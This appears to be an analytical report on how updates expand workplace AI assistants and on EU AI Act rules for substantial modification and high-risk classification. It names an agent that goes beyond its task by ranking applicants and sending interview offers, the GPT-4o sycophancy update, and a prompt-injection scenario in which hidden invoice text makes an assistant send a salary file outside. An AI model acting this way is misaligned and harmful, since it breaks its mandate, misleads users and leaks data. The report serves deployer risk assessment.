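Depending on the notice it received, a Norwegian company that had left Anthropic's models off in January could have found them turned on in Excel in May but off for editing in Word. Its risk assessment might still say that all processing stays in the region. That was a reasonable summary of the January default, but it could have become false without anyone at the company doing anything.

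### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

In early 2026, a safeguard failed in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which already had access to users' mailboxes. Customers can mark emails and documents as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep marked items away from Copilot. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using such emails in its answers anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, in which the company blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

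Microsoft told ITPro that the bug gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is an important limit on the harm, since the affected emails were the user's own. But a company may mark an email confidential because, for example, a client has forbidden AI processing. The breach then happens when Copilot processes the email, regardless of who reads the answer. The bug showed that a label and a policy together cannot be assumed to keep the text out of Copilot.

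Neither account gives the number of customers affected or records a specific loss. Office 365 IT Pros also asked whether the fault had always existed or came in with an update, which matters for change control. If an update caused it, a safeguard changed without customers being told, and if it had always existed, their original assessments were wrong. In either case, customers could not have found the fault by reading the product's feature list.

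A simple test might have revealed the fault. After the fix, a writer at Office 365 IT Pros sent a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. He argued that Microsoft could easily have tried this before release, since confidential mail obviously ends up in Sent Items. Customers can also run the test, and repeat it whenever the product changes.

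Some ways to turn off new functions arrived long after the functions themselves. Copilot Chat reached Word and other Office applications in September 2025. A year later, Asböck (2026), in *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat*, reported that Microsoft now let administrators disable it for all users or, for users with the premium licence, remove only its access to work data.

### Why tools are riskier together

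Access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act can each look acceptable in a risk assessment, but the risk is much greater when one assistant has all three.

An assistant that reads only an employee's own files and cannot send anything can expose little to anyone else. An assistant that browses the web without access to company data may encounter a malicious instruction, but it has no confidential information to leak. Outsiders have no way to instruct an assistant that can send messages but reads only what its user types.

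Suppose the company's text assistant has gained all of these functions. An outsider emails an invoice containing hidden text that instructs the assistant to find the salary spreadsheet and send it to an outside address. An employee then asks for a summary of her unread mail. The model receives her request and the outsider's text together, and it cannot reliably separate her instructions from the outsider's. If it follows both, it sends the spreadsheet outside the company. The outsider doesn't need to steal a password, because the assistant acts with the employee's permissions.

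This is why assessing each tool separately as it arrives can miss the most serious risk. An assistant can also act in ways other than sending email. If it can open a web address, it may be able to leak data by including the data in the address.

OpenAI released these functions to business customers over about a year and listed them separately in its release notes. In June 2025 it added connections to company file stores, and in August it added an agent that could browse public websites and fill in forms. In March 2026 it added the ability to draft emails and create documents in connected Google and Microsoft accounts. Each step was modest, and the connections and writing functions were off until an administrator enabled them. A company that approved all of them one at a time might never have assessed them together.

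### An agent that turned itself on

ChatGPT Work is the clearest recent case of a workplace assistant gaining new capabilities. OpenAI introduced it on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks. It can research a question, use connected applications and files, produce finished documents or spreadsheets, and run on a schedule. On web and mobile, it was off for Enterprise and Edu customers during a two-week preview. By 23 July it was on for members of those workspaces unless an owner or administrator had turned it off.

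A scheduled agent can work through several steps while its user is asleep, so deployers can no longer assume that a person asks, reads the answer and decides what to do next. HR's note to staff might still be correct in saying that ChatGPT answers questions, but it would leave out most of what matters. If the administrator connected the company's Outlook accounts in the spring so that staff could search their mail in a chat, Work could use that connection too, within the existing permissions.

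OpenAI kept several safeguards. Work asks its user to approve important actions. Where available, a default that OpenAI introduced in June lets ChatGPT read from connected applications automatically but makes it ask before doing anything that could have a significant outside effect, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Approval interrupts the attack in the invoice example if the employee reads the request before clicking, but people who approve dozens of routine actions a day may stop reading the requests.

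On 20 August, OpenAI added a plugin that lets the desktop application read and send a user's text messages on newer Macs. By default, it requires the user's approval before sending. Administrators can block the plugin through the existing setting for computer use, so a company that had allowed computer use for other reasons had to revisit that decision. On 25 August, OpenAI let administrators enable tasks that start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. This function is off by default, which is sensible because a Gmail trigger lets an outsider choose when the agent starts and write part of what it reads.

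Finer controls over browsers and desktop applications came on 3 September, eight weeks after Work was released. They let administrators restrict uploads, downloads and access to particular sites. A company that assessed Work in July could not have relied on them.

In the first ten months of 2026, OpenAI left at least a dozen new functions off until an administrator enabled them and turned on about six by default, either at once or after a preview, according to a rough count of its release notes. Most functions that write to outside systems or publish material were off by default. But memory, voice and Work were among those turned on, so a deployer cannot assume that a function is minor because it is on by default.

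Defaults can also change soon after launch. As of 21 May 2026, OpenAI's Enterprise customers had to contact the company to let staff share plugins, which package instructions and connections for particular tasks. On 5 June, sharing became available by default in eligible workspaces. GitHub planned a broader change for its coding assistant. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) reported that from 22 October, generally available features would turn on for business customers who had not configured the settings.

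The release notes show that one product now has the capabilities the invoice attack requires, but they give no success rates for attacks on Work or on tasks triggered by email.

### Voice and images

Voice in ChatGPT went through a similar sequence in the summer of 2026. On 23 July, OpenAI began offering business customers Live, a voice mode that users can interrupt and that can search the web. For the first two weeks, workspace owners had to enable it. It then became the default in every workspace where voice was already on, and OpenAI's notes mention no way to opt out except turning voice off altogether. Live gained file uploads in August and access to plugins and connected applications in September, subject to existing permissions.

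From the start, voice in the desktop application could also direct Work and control the computer. A company might have approved voice in 2025 as an easier way to type. By autumn 2026, the same approval covered part of a system that could act on spoken instructions, although staff also needed access to Work.

A voice recording can reveal things a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's accent, health or distress, and it may pick up people nearby who never agreed to take part. Under the GDPR, a recording becomes biometric data only when technical processing of the voice allows or confirms the identification of a particular person, and stricter rules apply when the purpose is to identify someone. So a deployer whose assistant gains voice needs to find out whether the supplier makes voiceprints or only converts speech into text, and whether it keeps the recording. The same distinction applies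 to photographs and facial recognition.

Meetings are harder still, because one person's choice affects everyone present. When OpenAI released meeting recording and transcription to Enterprise and Edu customers in June 2025, it left the function off by default. Endicott (2026) reported in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap* that licensed organisers had a simpler way to turn off the meeting AI in Microsoft Teams. Other participants still depend on the organiser to do so.

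Image input can expand without any change in what staff do. On 16 January 2025, ChatGPT Enterprise gained the ability to interpret pictures, graphs and diagrams inside PDF files. An employee uploading a CV as a PDF could now be giving ChatGPT the applicant's photograph as well as the text. A risk assessment that listed "text from uploaded documents" would have needed correcting. OpenAI's entry on the change mentions no setting that lets administrators refuse it.

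Image generation creates a different problem because it can produce new, false information about real people. On 10 April 2025, GPT-4o's image generation became the default in ChatGPT for all users. ChatGPT could already make images with an older model, DALL·E, so the change was partly in quality. Google went further. Its current list of features for Workspace Business plans includes AI avatars, synthetic voiceovers, speech translation and short generated videos, none of which were in its January 2025 announcement. Administrators can turn off Google Vids, the video application, or the separate Gemini app.

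An employer that assessed a writing assistant would have had little reason to consider what happens if someone uploads a colleague's photograph. That person could use it for harassment, as people did on a large scale when they made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ordinary business uses need attention too. A training video with an invented presenter raises few questions about personal data, but one that imitates the head of sales needs her agreement, and the company has to decide what to do with it when she leaves.

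### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour without adding any function. An update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites an example from CNN in which a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI withdrew the update.

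The new behaviour could matter a great deal to a deployer. *Proportional oversight* describes a hypothetical start-up that has built a mental health assistant on a general-purpose model. After a routine update, the assistant begins to echo patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance, and the company has to take it off the market. The CNN example makes this case plausible. In an ordinary office, the damage would probably be less visible, because a manager has no reason to report a fault when an assistant calls her plan brilliant.

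OpenAI's release notes for Enterprise and Edu record neither the update nor its withdrawal, so a business customer could not have learned from them whether its staff had used the affected version. An administrator could not have found the change by checking a list of features either, because ChatGPT had the same tools, memory and permissions before and after. The legal classification of a general office assistant would also have stayed the same. But the evidence about how ChatGPT answers had become unreliable. To notice this, a deployer would have needed a few test questions whose right answers are unwelcome, and a record of the model's earlier answers to them.

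## When is an update to a high-risk system a substantial modification in EU law?

An update to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. Whoever makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, including a new assessment. A deployer that only receives its supplier's update does not become the provider, but must still monitor the system and sometimes stop using it.

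These rules have no practical effect yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, along with the duties of providers and deployers, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement doesn't cover Article 43, on conformity assessment, but there is nothing to assess until the requirements apply. A company that buys a recruiting tool today may well still be using it when the requirements take effect.

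### The test in Article 3(23)

The definition in the European Commission's online copy of the Act has three parts, and the 2026 amendments left it alone:

1. The change comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
3. The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

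The requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A change only has to affect compliance with them, for better or worse. CERRE calls the definition neutral in direction, since a substantial modification could take a system out of the high-risk tier. On that reading, an update that makes a system more accurate can be a substantial modification.

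Most disputes will probably concern the second part, because the provider writes the first assessment and decides how many future changes it covers. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice. A provider that describes and assesses a wide range of updates in advance can release them later without repeating the assessment. If it assesses only the current product, more work remains for later, and some of it may fall on customers who adapt the system.

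The Act is not entirely consistent about which planned changes are exempt. Article 3(23) exempts any change that the provider foresaw or planned. Article 43(4) is narrower and exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider fixed the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes these as systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. The recital also calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A provider that plans an ordinary software update in its first assessment therefore probably has a good defence, because the words "not foreseen or planned" would otherwise have no effect on systems that don't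 learn.

CERRE proposes criteria for judging whether a change affects compliance. The change might add functions that bring new or greater risks, or it might significantly alter how well the system does its job or how biased, robust or interpretable it is. CERRE's typology of such changes adds a fourth layer, organisation, to the model, the system and the safeguards:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
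| Model | Training on different data or new human feedback, copying the model's abilities into a smaller one, adding a modality, removing something the model learned |
| System | Adding tools or data sources, adding software that lets the model act as an agent, rewriting its standing instructions |
| Safeguards | Reconfiguring filters, replacing guardrails, moving safety thresholds |
| Organisation | Changing who oversees the system, who monitors it after release, or how provider and deployer divide control |

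Organisational changes are easy to miss because the software stays the same. Suppose a company used to have two recruiters check every rejection that its screening tool proposed, and now has one recruiter check a sample. The company has removed most of the human oversight that the provider assumed when assessing the tool.

### A new assessment and possibly a new provider

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if only its current deployer will use it. This rule is in Article 43(4). The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the wording from before the 2026 amendments, but those amendments replaced only the third paragraph.

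The new assessment may not be much of an obstacle, because for most Annex III uses, including recruitment, providers check their own compliance without an outside assessor. Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications, and makers of regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law. A vendor of recruiting software therefore decides for itself whether an update is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment itself, so the vendor's silence doesn't prove to a customer that an update was minor.

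According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, any deployer, distributor, importer or other third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The new provider is then responsible for the assessment. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

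An original provider can avoid the duty to help the new provider by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. That exception hardly fits a system that was high-risk from the start. CERRE also points out that the Act does not appear to require a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider. The original provider may therefore not learn that it has lost that status until the customer asks it for documentation.

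### When the supplier makes the change

A deployer becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b) only if it makes the modification itself. When a vendor pushes an update to all its customers, the vendor remains the provider and must carry out any new assessment, even if the update is plainly substantial. This is slightly less certain when a deployer's administrator switches on an optional feature, but if the vendor built and assessed the feature and the administrator follows the vendor's instructions, the vendor still seems to be the one who changed the system.

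The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for the deployer. It must use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives these duties the same two starting dates as the rest of the high-risk rules.

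Deployers must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a recruiting tool started to reject women because of their sex after an update, the employer would probably have to report it, even though nobody was physically hurt.

These duties don't depend on whether the update was a substantial modification, because even an update planned years ahead can harm people. An update alone does not oblige the deployer to suspend anything. That duty applies only when the deployer has some reason to suspect a risk. The weakness is that Article 26 ties monitoring to the provider's instructions. If the provider changes the system but not the instructions, a deployer can follow them and still watch for the wrong faults.

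Article 26 also does not require a private company to check whether its supplier has carried out a new assessment. Public authorities must check that a system is in the EU's database before they use it. A private company would be sensible to ask its supplier anyway, because the company's own applicants or patients would suffer from a missing assessment.

### A recruiting tool and five changes

CERRE illustrates these rules with a hypothetical retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeding in performance reviews and attendance data that the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video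 recordings and recommends whether they suit the job.

CERRE considers the combination of changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. Promotion is a separate use under Annex III, and the new data and the video feature may both change the risks. A substantial modification would make the retailer the provider.

Adding video analysis would probably be a substantial modification even without the other changes. The vendor tested the original system on written applications, so those tests didn't cover whether the new feature marks people down for an accent or a facial disfigurement. If the vendor had added the feature, the same legal test would apply, but the vendor would have to do the assessment.

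CERRE then considers four less obvious changes and largely leaves the answers to future guidance, though the Act's wording makes some answers more plausible than others.

**Wider use** means that the retailer leaves the software and data alone but applies the tool to every job it advertises, including jobs in finance. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, which favours calling this a new purpose. But Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and the system here is unchanged. Recital 128 supports treating wider use as a substantial modification, because it calls for a new assessment whenever the intended purpose changes. CERRE finds expansion within a single Annex III use ambiguous and asks for guidance on it. The retailer has a problem under either reading, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which presumably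 limit the tool to entry-level jobs. It is similarly unclear whether the company that cut back its human checks made a change to the system.

The HR department might regard **retraining** as maintenance. It periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups, which can affect compliance with the requirements on accuracy and data. The exemption for systems that continue to learn fits badly, because staff retrain this model at intervals and it does not adapt by itself. The retailer would have a better argument that retraining is not a substantial modification if the vendor's first assessment had provided for it and limited how far the results for any group could move. Without such a plan, the retailer could become a provider by retraining the model.

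**Changed cut-offs** are made on the vendor's settings page, where HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the score needed for the shortlist. This involves no new code or training data, but it may still change the risks. For instance, giving more weight to unbroken employment would probably count against people who took parental leave. The vendor presumably foresaw that customers would use the settings it offers, and CERRE suggests that a broad enough first assessment might cover such adjustments. The retailer still needs to know what range the vendor assessed, since the settings page may allow changes outside it.

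**A swap of the underlying model** is the change customers are most likely to encounter. The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and the accuracy of the tool's predictions changes significantly. CERRE's answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the swap or the exemption for learning systems applies. The exemption seems a poor fit, because replacing a model is not learning. The vendor would then have to rely on its first assessment, but it cannot describe in 2027 how a model that nobody has trained yet will behave. It could instead commit to a procedure with a fixed set of tests, a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between groups. Whether a procedure is enough to make the change "foreseen" is probably the most important open question for products built on other companies' models.

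It is also unclear who makes the change when the vendor calls the model by an alias and the model's developer redirects that alias to a different model. It makes more sense to hold the vendor responsible than the developer, because the vendor chose to use an alias that could be redirected. The developer is arguably a third party that has modified a high-risk system, but it would be strange if it became the provider of every recruiting tool built on its model, most of which it doesn't know about.

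Vendors also test new versions of a live product on a random share of its users. CERRE notes that this could count as research or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment could trigger a new assessment. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, it allows supervised real-world tests, which require a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A retailer whose vendor runs tests in the live product should therefore find out whether they include real applicants.

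### An update that degrades somebody else's system

In the recruitment cases, somebody changes the system that may then cause harm. CERRE's hospital example, in which an update to a surgical risk score upsets the ward alarms, is harder because nobody has touched the alarms. The hospital uses four systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- The first estimates a patient's risk of major complications or of death within 30 days.
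- The second takes that rating into account when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give.
- The third monitors patients on the ward. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients rated high-risk, and looser ones for low-risk patients so that staff don't face too many alarms.
- The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The first vendor recalibrates its score on a larger and more recent group of patients, under a change plan it declared in advance (medical device law has its own rules on such plans). On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose it moves an 82-year-old woman from the high-risk class to the low-risk one. The new rating may well be more accurate, but the ward system then loosens her alarm thresholds, which its vendor validated on the old ratings. If her condition worsens, the alarm may come later, and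 the bed system may already be treating her as ready to go home.

Article 3(23) applies to one system at a time, and no single system here meets the test. CERRE finds it unclear where the modification lies and how the vendors and the organisation that combined their systems should divide responsibility.

Article 26 partly addresses this case by requiring a deployer that controls a system's input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hospital's information system passes the risk score to the ward alarms, so the hospital arguably controls that input. If so, it must recheck the alarms when the score changes, even if no vendor has to do a new assessment. The hospital is also probably the only party that knows all four systems are connected.

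### What to use until the guidelines appear

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Article 96* page lists them among the guidelines it must develop and gives no deadline. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a copy of a Commission announcement, also lists them as planned. The 2026 amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidance on the overlap with product safety law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help to decide whether a system is high-risk, not whether an update is a substantial modification.

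For now, the closest substitutes come from product law. The Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022 explains EU product rules in general and is not binding. As CERRE summarises it, a modified product counts as new if it meets three criteria:

1. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
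3. Somebody makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

The second criterion is the main difference from the AI Act. If a vendor switches to a model that is more accurate for every group of applicants and adds no new hazard, the recruiting tool isn't a new product under the Blue Guide. It might still be substantially modified under Article 3(23) of the Act, because that definition doesn't require an increase in risk. A vendor that relies only on the Blue Guide could therefore miss a required assessment.

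Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected, and it has to update the technical documentation only as far as necessary. If the same approach applies to AI, a vendor that adds video analysis would have to test the video feature and anything it affects, but could keep its earlier results for the rest. The guide also allows manufacturers to treat software updates as maintenance if the updates do not affect compliance.

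The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. CERRE describes draft Commission guidance that applies the definition to software updates. Under that draft, the main question is whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Factors include new attack routes or scenarios and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the final version came out on 27 July 2026. It is not binding either. It covers substantial modification and contains 67 practical examples on the law as a whole.

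This method works well for updates that give a system new tools. Letting a recruiting system read incoming email would give attackers a new way to reach it, so the update would probably be substantial if the vendor had not assessed that risk. A patch that closes a security hole normally would not be. The method helps much less with retraining, because a retrained system that begins to rank older applicants lower may have no new security weakness.

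CERRE wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime, so that providers don't hold back improvements for fear of another assessment. That concern is reasonable, because a vendor might otherwise leave a known bias uncorrected for months. But the hospital's update was also routine, and CERRE says that many small updates could add up to a substantial modification.

### How an update can end an older system's exemption

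Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules at first because they were already in use. The original Article 111(2), which Springlex reproduces, exempted high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly on or after that date. The European Union's amended text replaces the fixed date with the date when the high-risk rules begin to apply.

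The exemption does not cover prohibited practices. It also expires for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

According to a recital in the 2026 regulation, the exemption applies to a type and model of system, regardless of when each customer bought it. If a vendor lawfully sold one copy of a recruiting tool before December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards. A retailer could therefore buy the tool in 2029 and still be outside the high-risk rules.

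A system loses the exemption after a "significant" change to its design. Recital 177 of the original Act treats this as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which is a change the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment. But an exempt system may never have had that assessment, so on a literal reading, every later change that affects compliance would be unforeseen. A vendor with an old, exempt system could then have less freedom to update it than a competitor whose new system has gone through the full procedure.

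A deployer's duties can change even if it does nothing. Article 111(2) exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers, so it suspends the vendor's duties and also the retailer's duties under Article 26. If the vendor adds video analysis in March 2028, it must comply with the high-risk rules in full, including a conformity assessment. As the article is worded, the retailer's duties to monitor the tool, keep logs and suspend use when necessary begin at the same time.

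Products built on general-purpose models may not keep the exemption for long. Developers retire those models, sometimes within two years, and the vendor then has to replace the model or withdraw the product. The vendor has an interest in deciding that the replacement is not a significant change. A deployer that records a system as exempt should note which model version the exemption depends on, and ask the vendor for its reasoning when the model changes.

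## Can a new capability make a general-purpose assistant high-risk or prohibited?

A new capability does not by itself make a general-purpose assistant high-risk, because Article 6 of the AI Act classifies systems mainly by intended purpose. The assistant can become high-risk if the provider promotes the new function for a high-risk task or the deployer starts using it for one. The Act's prohibitions depend less on the provider's stated purpose, so a deployer can violate one with a product sold for something else.

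### Purpose before ability

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats that list as exhaustive, so a system intended for none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). How well a system can perform a listed use does not affect this classification. For example, a chatbot that its provider sells only for translating repair manuals is not high-risk under Article 6(2), even if it could also rank job applicants well, which is a listed use.

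An update that makes an assistant better at judging CVs therefore doesn't change its classification under Article 6(2), as long as its purpose stays the same. Human involvement doesn't change the purpose either. The Commission considers that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier simply by requiring a person to approve its results.

Purpose matters less for AI in regulated products. Article 6(1) covers safety components of products, such as medical devices, that need an outside conformity assessment. The European Union's 2026 amendments exclude systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This rule rarely applies to an office assistant. It might apply if an assistant gained the ability to control a computer and a hospital let it adjust infusion pumps,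 but only if the assistant counted as a component of the pump.

### A product sold for everything

An assistant that its provider advertises as useful for any kind of office work has a much less obvious intended purpose than a CV-screening tool. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission considers the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk.

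The Commission adds that this applies in particular where the system's functions and capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

Under this paragraph, a new function can change the assistant's classification in two ways. Suppose the provider of the text assistant excludes recruitment in its terms and advertises the product for translation and meeting notes. In the autumn the provider adds access to folders, and the launch page shows a manager asking for the five best applicants from a folder of CVs. The terms still exclude recruitment, but that exclusion is no longer consistent with the rest of the provider's material.

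Folder access could matter even without the launch page, because it makes screening 200 applicants practical and easy to predict. If the provider had never excluded recruitment, it could have argued in the spring that nobody would do this by pasting in one CV at a time. For a deployer, the launch page is legal evidence as well as advertising, so it is worth saving a dated copy with the terms of service.

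The Commission expects providers to assess a system's intended use before they put it on the market or into service. That timing suits a product with fixed functions better than one that gains new functions every few weeks.

### The objections to paragraph 12

BSA, a trade association for business software, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. It wants the Commission to take account of contractual limits and to give examples of sufficient limits. It also wants a customer who chooses a high-risk use to bear the responsibility, because the provider may be unable to see or control what its customers do.

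The blogger abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, argues that industry critics misstate paragraph 12. He has a point about the wording. Under that paragraph, ability alone does not make a system high-risk, and a provider can avoid the classification by setting clear limits and keeping to them in its marketing.

Articles 3(12) and 25(1)(c) of the Act strengthen BSA's objection to paragraph 12. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the Commission distinguishes this from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to widen the purpose. The Commission could reply that a use the provider never excluded is not misuse. Paragraph 12 is harder to reconcile with Article 25(1)(c), which assumes that general-purpose systems start outside the high-risk tier and that customers sometimes bring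 them into it. If most assistants were high-risk from the start, that rule would rarely apply.

BSA's point about visibility is also more convincing for API access than for ready-made assistants. An API provider may know almost nothing about the applications its customers build, while the provider of a ready-made assistant runs the product, chooses its functions and writes the examples that show staff what to ask.

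The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. There was no sign of an adopted version in early December. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to use the guidelines as their starting point, so a company that classifies a system differently from the guidelines should record its reasons.

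### When the deployer supplies the purpose

Article 25(1)(c) applies when a deployer or another third party changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider and must carry out the conformity assessment. The company in CERRE's earlier example became a provider this way when it built a recruiting tool on a licensed system.

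Paragraph 12 matters a lot to deployers because the rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. Suppose an employer uses a general assistant to rank job applicants after the Annex III rules start to apply in December 2027. If the assistant's intended purpose already includes recruitment, its supplier is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer has only a deployer's duties. But if the supplier has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the employer has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider.

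The employer may also get little help, because a supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses is exempt from the usual duty to assist a new provider. CERRE points out that Article 25(4), which separately requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to provide information and assistance, has no such exception. It is unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses would still owe assistance under Article 25(4).

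### HR staff who compare CVs

In another of CERRE's cases, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. A low threshold for becoming a provider would make many ordinary employers responsible for high-risk systems as providers, which CERRE considers contrary to the Act's risk-based approach.

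Article 6(3) provides some help with tasks on the edge of an Annex III use. It lets a provider exempt a system if the system is intended only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

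The exemption never applies to profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. The Commission also wants to interpret the four conditions narrowly. In its view, a system goes beyond a procedural task if it scores or ranks material or sorts it into "useful" and "less useful", and beyond preparation if it recommends an outcome in a particular case.

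By these standards, copying each applicant's degrees and years of experience into a table is probably a preparatory task. If the HR employee asks which applicant is strongest, the answer is an evaluation of individuals and very likely profiling. Summaries are harder to classify, because one that omits relevant experience or emphasises a gap in employment can influence the decision almost as much as a low score.

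New functions can change what staff use an assistant for without any decision by management. An employee who can paste in only one CV at a time would probably ask for a summary, but is likely to ask for a shortlist once the assistant can open the whole folder.

Even if the task is high-risk, someone must also have changed the system's purpose. CERRE asks for guidance on high-risk uses that develop through the everyday actions of staff rather than a deliberate decision. An employer that forbids ranking candidates and checks that staff comply can reasonably argue that it never adopted that purpose. The argument would be weak for an employer that knows recruiters request shortlists every week and lets them continue.

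### Teachers who draft exams

CERRE's university case is similar but somewhat easier. Teachers use the assistant to write assignments and exam questions from their course material. It also produces sample solutions, which they use when marking by hand. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, and CERRE again finds it unclear whether the assistant's contribution is close enough to that evaluation to be covered.

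Drafting questions does not evaluate any student. A sample solution has more influence, since an error in it could make students lose marks for correct answers. But it is the same for every student and contains no personal data, so it seems more like general input to the teacher's assessment than an evaluation of a particular student. The preparatory exemption therefore fits this case better than it fits the comparison of job applicants.

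Image input could change that, because if the assistant can read handwriting, a teacher can photograph a stack of exam papers and ask how well each one matches the sample solution. The assistant is then evaluating the students' work, and that remains its purpose even if the teacher checks the marks afterwards. A university that had classified the assistant as a drafting aid would need to revisit that classification or tell teachers not to use it for marking.

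CERRE attributes part of the difficulty in both cases to the lack of a baseline. A high-risk system's conformity assessment records the system's purpose, so later uses can be compared with it. A general assistant normally has no such record. Deployers can partly fill the gap by writing down which tasks they approved the assistant for and which they ruled out.

### An agent that enters a high-risk task by itself

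In the hardest of CERRE's cases, the provider adds tool use, planning and reasoning to a general assistant, so it can act with much less supervision. Once an organisation connects the agent to its information systems, the agent may contribute to a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for that purpose.

For example, a manager might ask the agent to clear the backlog in the company's careers mailbox, expecting it only to acknowledge applications and arrange interview dates. Instead, the agent reads 80 applications, scores them against the job advertisement, offers interviews to the top ten and drafts rejections for the others. A tool sold for screening applicants in this way would be a high-risk system.

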